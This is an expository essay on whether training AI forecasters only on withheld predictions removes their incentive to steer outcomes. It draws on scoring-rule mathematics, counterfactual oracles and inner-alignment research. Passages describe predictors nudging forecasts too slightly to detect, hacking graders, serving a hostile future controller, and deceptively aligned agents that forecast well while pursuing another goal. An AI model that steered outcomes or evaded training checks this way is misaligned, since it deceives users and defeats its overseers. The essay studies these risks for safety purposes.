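# Whether removing influence from training labels stops a predictor from seeking influence

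## Predictors, influence, and the difference between a reward and a learned goal

A predictor is a trained AI system that outputs probabilities for events and takes no other action. AI safety researchers have long been interested in such systems, which they usually call "oracle AI". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea that a machine that forecasts without pursuing goals of its own could be safer than one that acts, and still be useful for many purposes. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the events being forecast. A predictor trained on real outcomes may then score better by influencing those outcomes. One remedy is to train it only on forecasts that nobody saw until the event was over. This removes the reward for influencing outcomes, but it is less clear how it affects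 the goal, if any, that the system learns in training.

Human forecasters ran into this problem long before machines did. One evening in January 1981, Joseph Granville, who sold a stock-market newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers, had 30 workers telephone the customers of his early-warning service and tell them to sell everything. The next day, according to McKibben's account from the time, *Bull Market by the Horns*, sell orders were so heavy that 100 stocks could not open for trading, volume reached a record 93.7 million shares, and prices fell 23.8 points. Newsday put the drop in the Dow Jones average at 2.4 percent. Granville congratulated himself on predicting the market's peak to the day. No one could have told from the price record alone whether he had predicted the drop or caused it.

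A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because someone published it, but publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, after which infections do not rise. Machine forecasts also affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites the property company Zillow, whose house-price predictions affect sale prices. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) conjectures that predictions have some effect on outcomes in every significant social prediction problem.

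### Labels and proper scoring rules

Training or judging a predictor requires comparing its forecasts with what happened. The recorded outcome is called the label. For a yes/no event, the label y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of a forecast f is the squared difference between the forecast and the label, (f − y)². In this form the score is a penalty, so lower is better.

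Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 0.7 receives a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates and reports 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. In general, when the true chance is q and the forecaster reports f, the expected penalty is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster reports q, and the second measures the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change. A scoring rule is proper if no report does better in expectation than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score used to train language models.

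All of this depends on q being fixed. Boeken and colleagues note that the mathematician John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. A forecaster who can influence the event can reduce the term q(1 − q) by making the event nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to.

A bank run shows what follows. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the paper. They suppose that the chance of a run, given the published figure, is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Three forecasts then make themselves exactly right, namely 10, 60 and 90 percent. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Putting their formula through the Brier score gives these figures:

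| Published chance of a run | Actual chance once published | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast that probably leaves the bank standing gets the same score as the one that probably ruins it. Of all forecasts from 0 to 100 percent, the best score goes to 100 percent, which overstates the chance of a run by more than five percentage points and helps bring down the bank.

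The pattern is not limited to this invented formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. Chan (2022) likewise finds in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world.

A better scoring rule could solve only part of the problem. Chan constructs rules for yes/no events that avoid it within his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for such events, if the forecast's influence is bounded, a rule can bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Accuracy is also not the only concern, since the 90 percent forecast in the table is perfectly accurate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025)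 similarly concludes, by a different argument, that accurate prediction of social events is always achievable, in a sense he makes precise, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Having influence and seeking it

People use the word "influence" for several different facts about a forecaster, and the case for withholding forecasts depends on keeping them apart.

A predictor has influence when its output changes what happens. This requires no intention, and the output need not even be a forecast. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, AI has displaced white-collar workers en masse and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent. Citrini stated in the essay that it was not a prediction, but the Dow lost more than 800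 points the next day, and DePorre (2026) named the essay as the main reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have caused part of the week's dip.

Whether a forecaster is rewarded for influence depends on the arrangements around him. Granville thought an analyst's own investments would colour his judgment, according to Time's *The Prophet Off Profits*, and he owned no shares. He therefore made no trading profit when his forecasts caused prices to fall. But a forecast that came true brought in subscribers whether he had foreseen the fall or caused it, so he was still rewarded for moving the market.

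A forecaster can also reason about its influence. The newspaper's AI must do this to be accurate, because the chance of a run depends on what the paper prints. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that an honest predictor may forecast the downstream effects of its own outputs, and that these forecasts remain predictions about the world so long as it does not choose them to bring about an outcome it prefers.

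Influence-seeking means choosing an output for the sake of its effect. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, give an example that isolates it. Suppose that publishing "80 percent A, 20 percent B" would make those figures correct, and that publishing "30 percent A, 70 percent B" would make those figures correct instead. A predictor that only reports its estimates has no reason to prefer either forecast, so something incidental will determine which one it gives. A predictor that maximizes its expected score picks the first because the resulting outcome is easier to predict, with an expected penalty of 0.16 under the Brier score rather than 0.21. Both predictors have influence and may fully understand it, but only the score-maximizing one chooses its forecast for its effect.

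The distinction matters most for very capable systems. Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or controlled by a hostile machine, in which case a strong enough search for predictability would be catastrophic. This is speculation about extreme cases, but the bank run already shows pressure in the same direction. A predictor that does not seek to make the world more predictable may still publish the 90 percent forecast and sink the bank, but it will not influence outcomes across thousands of questions in pursuit of one goal.

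The outside evidence leaves open whether Granville chose his advice for its effect. He boasted to Time of having moved the market 31 points in a day, which shows that he knew his power and enjoyed it. McKibben reports that Granville had told a newspaper the previous autumn that he would use his "sell signal" sometime that winter, which casts some doubt on the claim that his indicators determined the date.

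### What training puts into a system

Knowing the score on which developers trained a machine is not enough to determine what goal it learned, because of how training works.

A neural network is a large calculation governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient training starts with more or less arbitrary values for them. For each example, it computes the penalty, works out how the penalty would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. In the simplest predictor, the forecast is a single parameter. If the parameter is 0.60 and the event happens, the slope of the Brier penalty is 2 × (0.60 − 1) = −0.8, and with a step size of 0.05 the parameter moves to 0.64. If the event doesn't happen, it moves to 0.54. Over many events that occur 70 percent of the time, the parameter drifts to around 0.7 and hovers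 there.

The step treats the label as given, even though a different forecast could have produced a different label once forecasts have readers. If the newspaper's AI is trained this way on what follows its published forecasts, each step on average moves the forecast towards the chance of a run that the forecast has just produced. By the formula above, a predictor that starts above 60 percent settles at around 90, and one that starts below 60 settles at around 10. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that repeated gradient descent leads to or near fixed points. The predictor ends up publishing self-fulfilling and possibly ruinous forecasts, although no step favoured one fixed point over another because it was easier to predict.

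Other procedures do reward steering in the full sense. In reinforcement learning, the update credits an output with whatever score followed it, including any part earned by changing the outcome. A developer creates the same effect by training several versions of a predictor and keeping the one with the best record on public forecasts.

Even then, the reward is part of the training procedure, which computes it outside the network, uses it to adjust the parameters, and stops computing it when training ends. The parameters that remain produced low penalties on the training examples, but they could have done so in many different ways. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Designers have optimized bottle caps to keep water in, for example, but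 a bottle cap is not trying to keep water in. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective represented inside it. That depends on the system's internal workings, and its behaviour may not reveal whether it does so.

The training objective is the score that the training procedure improves. The learned goal is whatever the trained system itself selects its outputs to achieve, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective and the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two. It can arise even when the score is exactly what the designers wanted, unlike the more familiar problem of choosing the wrong score.

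Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference between a reward and a learned goal with human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people do not on the whole care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. They offer this as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny. The machine illustration is a thought experiment about an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. The difference between them becomes apparent only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. There, the agent that heads for red things still navigates well, but toward objects it was not meant to seek.

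A predictor may have no learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues say that training need not produce an optimizer, and that image classifiers, for example, generally are not optimizers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a model trained purely to predict text might be internally: a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its penalty, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, or an agent that seeks power and predicts well only as a means to it (deceptive alignment). The first two need not involve a goal. The last two have goals that the effects of their forecasts on the world could help or hinder. All five could behave alike on a training set.

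Two questions remain about withholding forecasts until their events are over. Does it remove the reward for steering outcomes? If it does, could a predictor still learn a goal that it would serve by using its forecasts to steer outcomes?

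## How withholding forecasts removes the reward for steering outcomes

Holdout training withholds a random share of forecasts until their events are over and updates the predictor on those alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early form of this random selection as a way to save human labour, in a blog post, *Human in counterfactual loop*, which survives on the website Arbital. He imagined an autonomous system, trading assets or operating heavy machinery, that needs a person's judgment far more often than any person could supply it. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that lands heads about once in 100,000 flips. It consults a person, who may reply long afterwards, only if the coin lands heads. Whatever the result, it predicts what the person would say if the coin landed heads, and acts on that prediction.

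The coin makes it possible to check an answer to the hypothetical question "what would the person have said?", which normally nobody can do. If the predictor cannot foresee the flip, the question amounts to "given that the coin lands heads, what will the person say?", and sometimes the coin does land heads and the person answers. Holdout training makes the question "what would happen if nobody read this forecast?" testable in the same way.

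### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used a random draw to prevent manipulation. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes its reward, and can give at least one answer that would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest reward available. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If its designers switched it off every time before anyone read its answer, release would come too late to earn it any reward, but it would earn nothing for a true answer either.

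Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability an "erasure" occurs, which means that nobody sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the event, and scores the answer against what happened. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers can earn anything, so what matters to the oracle is E(F | E, o), the expected value of F given an erasure and the answer o. But an answer that nobody reads cannot affect F, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible o. The scoring rule now works as it does for any quantity outside the forecaster's control, and the best answer is o = E(F | E). *Modeling AGI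 Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by drawing the causal links. In the diagram, nothing leads from the actual world, where people read the answer, to the reward, so the incentive to influence that world vanishes.

The published answers are worth reading only if the oracle can't predict the draw. A published answer earns zero reward whatever its content, so if the oracle could predict that an answer would be published, the reward would give it no reason to make that answer truthful.

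The design also limits what people can ask, because the automated system has to determine the true answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle and reading its answer, because other predictors can contaminate a withheld outcome, as Hubinger and colleagues also warn.

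In a follow-up post, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) answered a question from Christiano by concluding that a simple sequence predictor, which only predicts the next item in a series, could replace the reward-seeking agent. The predictor sees a special message whenever an erasure occurs, and it always predicts the next observation as if it had just seen that message.

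### What each kind of training optimizes

Let p be the forecast, Y(p) the outcome if people read it, and Y(unread) the outcome if nobody does. S is a proper score, with higher values better. Online scoring means training on the outcomes of forecasts that people saw and could act on. It optimizes

E[S(p, Y(p))]

in which p appears twice, once as the forecast and once as a cause of the outcome. A predictor can therefore improve its score by describing the event better or by changing it. Holdout training at rate e, where e is the share of forecasts withheld, optimizes

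e × E[S(p, Y(unread))]

because the developer makes no update on the rest. Here p appears only once. The factor e multiplies every forecast's score equally, so it has no effect on which forecast is best. If the event has probability q₀ when nobody reads the forecast, the best answer under a strictly proper rule is p = q₀.

The Brier penalty shows exactly what has dropped out. Let q(p) be the chance of the event once people have read the forecast p. The expected penalty under online scoring is (p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)), and its slope, the rate at which the penalty changes as the forecast rises, is

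2(p − q(p)) + q′(p)(1 − 2p)

where q′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast. The first term pulls the forecast towards the chance of the event. The second is the reward for steering. Suppose that higher forecasts make the event likelier. Then for any forecast above one half the second term is negative, and raising the forecast further lowers the penalty by making the event more certain, even if the forecast was already accurate. When nobody reads the forecast there is no response, so q′ is zero and only 2(p − q₀) remains.

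Withholding forecasts therefore removes a reward for steering when a predictor is trained by reinforcement learning, or when a developer keeps the best of several predictors. An ordinary gradient step takes the label as given, so it never included the second term, and withholding changes only the first. The forecast now moves towards q₀ rather than towards a probability that the forecast itself produced, which stops the drift into self-fulfilling forecasts that occurred with the newspaper's AI.

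The contrast is easy to compute for a simpler bank than the one in the newspaper example. This bank fails with probability 0.1 if nobody reads the forecast or if the published forecast is below 0.3. If the predictor publishes a forecast of 0.3 or more, depositors panic and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

| Forecast of failure | Expected Brier penalty if published | Expected Brier penalty if withheld |
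|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.8644 |

Both forecasts are exactly right once published, so each is penalized only for the remaining uncertainty about whether the bank fails. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.1 and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the forecast of 0.98, so online scoring rewards causing the panic. When forecasts are withheld, there is no panic, and the bank fails with probability 0.1 whatever the forecast. The forecast of 0.98 then has an expected penalty of (0.98 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.8644, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 0.1.

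This holds for any rate e above zero, although learning is slow when the rate is low. It fails if the developer also trains on the published forecasts. Suppose she withholds one forecast in 20 but scores all of them. The forecast of 0.98 then has an average score of 0.05 × 0.8644 + 0.95 × 0.0196, or about 0.062, which is better than 0.09. For this bank, some forecast high enough to start the panic will score best whenever she scores everything and withholds fewer than one in eleven.

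### Wei Dai's conditions

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) translates Armstrong's design into machine learning terms. An episode is one round of question, answer and outcome, and an erasure means that the developer has selected the episode for training. The paper lists three characteristics that the training must have.

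In supervised training, only an automated system sees the predictor's output during a training episode, and it only computes a simple distance between that output and a label. Dai considered this safer than reinforcement learning because it gives the predictor little opportunity to tamper with its reward. He added that the labels must be independent of the predictor. Its output has to stay in a protected system until it is scored, so that it cannot affect the label. People may still look at the question, since they may need it to produce the label.

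Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the predictor. He argued that even if the grader is hard to hack, developers are still running a system "that is looking for ways to hurt you." Dai replied that a stored output and a simple distance calculation seemed much less risky than the alternatives. Christiano answered that gradient descent would not optimize for hacking the grader, and that the worry belongs under inner alignment. Dai then added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind. He now thought that a predictor trying to reduce its actual error and one trying to reduce the grader's reading would behave identically in any training episode where no hacking took place.

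The training must also use online learning, meaning that the predictor keeps learning for as long as it is in use. This is different from online scoring and is compatible with learning from withheld forecasts alone. Dai included it so that the predictor could eventually adjust when the world or the questions change. He warned that a predictor built with current techniques might perform very badly before it adjusts, possibly in a malign way. Adjusting takes longer when events are slow, because a withheld forecast about the next decade yields no label for ten years.

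Finally, the developer must select the training episodes at random. For this condition Dai relied on an argument of Christiano's.

### What random selection guarantees

In a second post on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano described two problems with the usual workflow, in which developers collect and label data, train a system, and deploy it. The world may drift away from the training data, or the data may contain chance correlations that do not hold in use. He therefore proposed to keep training during deployment on a random subset of the real cases, choosing each case only after the system has made its decision about it. He argued that as long as the learner cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there cannot be "any noticeable difference between the training and test data", so a learner that behaves well in training must also behave well in use.

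The claim can be put precisely. Let X be everything the predictor can observe when it makes its forecast p, and let Z be 1 if the developer withholds the forecast and 0 if she publishes it. If Z is statistically independent of X and p together, then

P(X, p | Z = 1) = P(X, p | Z = 0)

so any habit that shows in the forecasts turns up equally often among the withheld and the published ones. A predictor cannot be honest in training and manipulative in public if it has no way of telling which is which.

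The method depends on that independence. The predictor must not be able to infer the draw from anything it observes, such as the type of question, the time of day or a weakness in the random number generator. A developer who withheld forecasts only on low-stakes questions would break this condition, because the predictor could treat those questions differently from the rest. Operators would also break it if they published every alarming forecast immediately because it seemed too important to withhold, since the draw would then depend on p. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need cryptographically secure random numbers to choose their training cases. He wanted to check that a nearly perfect solution exists for extreme cases and requires fairly few resources.

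The guarantee also concerns frequencies, so it offers limited protection against rare failures. Suppose a predictor gives a dangerous forecast once in 10,000 questions, and the developer withholds one forecast in 20. On average, training catches one dangerous forecast in every 200,000 questions, while readers see 19 others. If a single one could do irreparable harm, matching frequencies offer little protection.

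"Behaviour" here means the forecasts themselves. The guarantee does not cover what happens after people read them, which by design differs from the training cases. It also does not establish which goal, if any, produced the forecasts.

### Forecasts about a world in which nobody read them

Withholding forecasts during training removes the reward for influencing outcomes, but published forecasts can still influence them. In a version of the bank example with one number changed, the bank fails with probability 0.35 if nobody reads the forecast, so holdout training teaches the predictor to answer 0.35. Publishing that figure starts the panic, which raises the probability of failure to 0.98. The predictor had no incentive to cause a failure, but its forecast made one almost certain and was wrong by 63 percentage points.

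Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, generalizes this objection. The forecast is conditional on nobody reading it, and people who ask for it already know that they will read it. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the forecast describes a situation other than the one they are in.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested how accurate this design is when its predictions are made public. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, giving it feedback only when its prediction had been erased before anyone saw it. When nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the public saw it, the profit was 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of whatever the network had predicted. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. For a company that would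 make 6 unobserved, the network learns to predict 6, but if that prediction is published, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only public prediction that would have come true is 10.5. The experiment illustrates that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. This network was too simple to plot an escape under any reward, so the result is no evidence about whether the design restrains a system that could.

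People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Doctors, for instance, want to know how likely a patient is to fall ill without treatment. If doctors treat everyone whom a risk score marks as high-risk, and the treatment works, those patients stay well, and a new score trained on their records will wrongly rate similar people as safe. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose much the same remedy as withholding forecasts, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. They would update the score on a holdout set, a part of the population whose treatment the score does not guide. They also present ways to choose the set's size and demonstrate them on a recent score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger set improves the updated score but leaves more patients without the benefit of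 a score. Holdout training of forecasters has the same drawback, because nobody can act on a withheld warning of a real bank failure.

Heitzig would have the oracle predict what will happen once people have read its answer, instead of what would happen if no one read it. Since several answers may then be self-fulfilling, he asks for a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance so that the oracle has no choice to make. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how readers react, the set runs from the unread probability to the self-fulfilling one that repeated asking would reach. For the altered bank, that would be the range from 0.35 to 0.98. This range is much vaguer than 0.35 alone, but it alerts the reader to the possible panic.

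### The problems Dai left open

Armstrong and O'Rourke concluded that their designs were "both safe and useful" for systems ranging from weak predictors to potential superintelligences, provided that each task remains a self-contained episode and operators take certain precautions when using several oracles. Dai still thought this statement was wrong or misleading. Besides the problem of changing conditions, he listed four general dangers of oracles that the counterfactual design does not remove.

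Two of them concern the label. In what Dai calls "benign induction", an oracle comes to believe that it is living in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will at some point alter its training signal. Its best answer is then whatever those operators will reward, which might be something that helps them take over the world. "Reward takeover" doesn't involve a simulation. The oracle foresees that a hostile AI or government will gain control of its training data, and it gives answers that benefit that future controller at the expense of its present user. In both cases the oracle may be pursuing exactly the score that the derivation describes, but the assumption that the recorded label will be the true outcome Y(unread) fails.

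A third danger is that an oracle unable to predict a person's behaviour exactly might instead predict a humanlike agent with values that no human has. Dai raises this as a question and does not argue that it will happen.

The last item is inner alignment. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof assumes an oracle that maximizes the reward they define. But Dai points out that training may not produce a model with the intended objective, which is to minimize its penalty on the current episode alone, assuming that episode is selected for training. He and his commenters debated one such failure, a predictor that also cares about its scores in later episodes. Dai doubted that gradient descent would settle on such a predictor. But he also thought inner alignment could fail in so many other ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general rather than prevent the failures one at a time.

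## Why clean labels leave the learned goal undetermined

A label is clean when the forecast it scores could not have affected it. Withheld forecasts have clean labels if the operators follow the rules, and so do forecasts about events that were over before the predictor existed. Steering the outcome earns no reward in either case. But clean labels come only from forecasts that nobody read, and people will read most of the predictor's forecasts once it is in use. Several goals fit a training record made up of clean labels, and they lead to different behaviour when forecasts have readers.

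### What each source of labels rewards and penalizes

Online scoring rewards steering whenever training credits a forecast with everything that followed it. Training on historical data, such as the text language models learn from, does not. As Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, this data contains no case in which the model's own forecast changed an outcome, so the model has no incentive to take its influence into account. It also contains no case in which the forecast should have changed the outcome and did not, so the model has no incentive to ignore its influence either. When someone first asks the model about a future that its readers can change, its response depends on how it generalizes to cases unlike those it trained on.

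Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on past share prices and news articles. Its owners ask for the price of a stock a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model accounts for the effect of its own forecast on the price, it might predict a decline, which leads people to sell, which causes the decline. Readers' good sense offers limited protection, because anyone who hears a credible forecast of a fall does better by selling, even if everyone would rather the price rose. Hubinger and colleagues add that the training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions. A model could therefore learn to account for its own influence without being rewarded for doing so.

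Random withholding supplies evidence that historical data lacks. In the bank example, the chance of failure jumps from 0.10 to 0.98 once depositors read a forecast of 0.3 or more. If the question concerns a bank in 1995, a predictor that accounts for its own influence gives the same answer as one that ignores it, because a forecast made today cannot affect depositors in 1995. If the bank is open now and the developer withholds one forecast in 20, the two may give different answers. A predictor that accounts for its influence can forecast 0.936, because a high forecast will start a panic 19 times out of 20 and the overall chance of failure will then be 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936. That forecast is accurate overall, but when it is withheld, the bank fails only one time in ten. The expected Brier penalty on those occasions is (0.936 − 0.10)² + 0.09, or about 0.79, compared with 0.09 for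 a forecast of 0.10. Training on them therefore moves the forecast strongly towards 0.10.

This advantage can disappear if several developers withhold forecasts independently. A commenter on Wei Dai's post observed that oracles with separate random draws could learn from each other, because erasing one oracle's answer leaves the others' answers visible. Suppose two developers each withhold one forecast in 20. When one withholds a forecast, the other's is still public 95 percent of the time. If both predictors have settled on 0.936, the bank fails in 93.6 percent of the cases from which either one learns, so training leaves the forecast unchanged. Together the two forecasts sustain the panic, even though neither predictor gains anything by using its own forecast to steer the outcome. The commenter proposed that developers coordinate on a single draw.

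### How little a small distortion costs

The penalty in the bank example is severe because the distortion is large. A predictor that shifts a withheld forecast by d from the true chance adds only d² to its expected Brier penalty. Suppose the depositors are more nervous, and a published forecast of 0.12 is enough to start the run. By moving its forecast from 0.10 to 0.12, a predictor raises the bank's chance of failing from 10 percent to 98 percent whenever people read the forecast. The shift adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty for each withheld forecast, on top of the 0.09 that an honest predictor also incurs.

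Chance variation in the outcomes easily hides a penalty of that size. If the bank fails, the forecast of 0.12 scores better than the honest one by 0.0356, and if the bank survives, it scores worse by 0.0044. On average, the honest forecast scores better by 0.0004, but the standard deviation of the difference from one bank to the next is 0.012, 30 times as large. The table shows how many withheld forecasts a developer would need before the average difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. These counts are for a developer who has an honest predictor to compare with, and for a set of questions that all concern banks of this kind.

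| Published figure that starts the run | Cost of the nudge per withheld forecast | Withheld forecasts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0400 | 36 |
| 0.15 | 0.0025 | 576 |
| 0.12 | 0.0004 | 3,600 |
| 0.11 | 0.0001 | 14,400 |

At a rate of one in 20, collecting 3,600 withheld forecasts takes 72,000 questions, and people read the other 68,400 answers.

The developer would probably notice something much sooner if she compared the published forecasts with their outcomes, because banks rated at 12 percent would be failing almost every time. She can do this without training on those outcomes. But the comparison would show only that the forecasts have influence. A bank whose true chance of failing is 12 percent would suffer the same run after an honest forecast, so the failures do not show that the predictor chose its figures to cause them.

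Small distortions also carry little penalty where readers react gradually. If each point added to the forecast adds k points to the chance of the event, a distortion of d changes that chance by kd and carries a penalty of d². Halving the distortion halves its effect but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a predictor gets the most influence for a given total penalty by spreading small distortions over many questions.

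Training does exert some pressure against a steady preference of this kind. Suppose a predictor's objective gives the event happening a weight w relative to accuracy. The predictor then chooses d to minimize d² − wkd, which gives d = wk/2 and an extra penalty of w²k²/4 on withheld forecasts. The slope of that penalty with respect to w is wk²/2, which is positive for any w above zero, so gradient descent would reduce w if a single parameter controlled it. But the slope shrinks along with w, so training corrects a weak preference more slowly than a strong one. In a real network, many parameters with other uses might jointly produce the preference, and random variation in the labels could easily outweigh such a small slope.

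A predictor can distort some forecasts without worsening its expected score. Suppose it has to report whole percentages and estimates a 10.5 percent chance that a bank will fail. Reporting 10 and reporting 11 then have exactly the same expected penalty. If depositors would run at 11 but stay calm at 10, the choice between them decides what happens to the bank. A predictor that always rounds towards the outcome it prefers has the same expected score as one that rounds at random. The expected scores are also nearly equal whenever the evidence is too thin to separate two neighbouring forecasts.

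### Outputs and situations that withheld labels do not reach

Some questions never produce a withheld label. Operators may exempt urgent questions because they cannot wait for the answer. Many policy questions have no outcome to record, since the answer to "what would happen if the regulator closed this bank?" becomes known only if the regulator closes it. Officials ask such questions because they intend to act on the answers, and a predictor can recognize them by their wording. Honesty learned on other questions may well carry over to these, but if the predictor does not answer them honestly, there will be no labels to correct it with.

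A predictor in the strict sense outputs only probabilities, but forecasting systems built on language models often explain their forecasts too. These explanations also go unscored, in their case because the Brier score depends only on the probability. One explanation for a forecast of 0.10 might describe the bank's large reserves, while another might focus on the customers who withdrew their savings last week. Depositors could stay calm after reading the first and withdraw their money after reading the second, but if the developer withholds the forecast, both explanations receive the same penalty. Holdout training shapes the reasoning only to the extent that it helps produce an accurate number. The developer can avoid this problem by publishing the number alone, but readers then have no way to judge how the predictor reached it.

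*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how a wrong goal can survive training when the situations that would expose it occur rarely or never. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well in training as "go to the cheese". The paper calls a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse that pursues the corner there can do badly at finding the cheese.

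Their first theorem compares the share of training situations that are distinguishing with the tolerance of training. The tolerance is how far an agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may fall below the best possible before training would reject it. If the share is no larger than the tolerance, there exists an agent that passes training and then pursues the wrong goal as well as possible in deployment. With a tolerance of 0.002, for example, an agent that ignores the cheese could pass if only one maze in 1,000 is distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which agents training favours, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often training would produce such an agent.

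This reasoning comes from research on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it also applies to forecasts. A predictor that nudges its answer by 0.02 on one question in 100 adds an average of only 0.000004 to its loss per withheld forecast, and hardly any realistic training process would be precise enough to rule out such a predictor.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also offer a remedy. An adversary chooses the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, instead of the situations being drawn from a fixed distribution. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if an agent comes within the tolerance of the best possible result against this adversary, it also comes that close to the best possible result on its intended goal, however the mix of situations changes. In their experiments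 in simple grid mazes, existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training but did not always succeed.

The remedy requires developers to train the predictor in the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour there. This is hard to do if the predictor would steer only when it was sure its forecast would be read. The distinguishing situations are then published forecasts, and training on their outcomes would bring back the reward for steering. The developer could try training on questions that look certain to have their forecasts published, while withholding those forecasts. That would work only as long as the predictor could not tell these questions from ones whose forecasts really would be published.

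### Goals that fit the same record

Suppose a predictor can tell whether people will read a given forecast, and that it never had a chance to alter a label during training. At least five goals are then compatible with a perfect record on withheld forecasts. The table shows what each goal would lead to for the bank where a published forecast of 0.3 or more starts the panic.

| Goal | Forecast that nobody will read | Forecast that people will read | When able to alter the label |
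|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the true error | 0.10 | 0.98, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict | Makes the event match the forecast |
| Minimize the computed score | 0.10 | Undetermined, because nobody scores it | Changes the event, the record or the grader, whichever is easiest |
| Predict the unread world | 0.10 | 0.10 | Leaves it alone |
| Predict the actual world, including its own effect | 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.98, both of which would be accurate | Allows for any effect it has, but has no reason to seek one |
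| Pursue something else and forecast well meanwhile | 0.10 | Whatever serves the other goal | Alters it if that serves the other goal |

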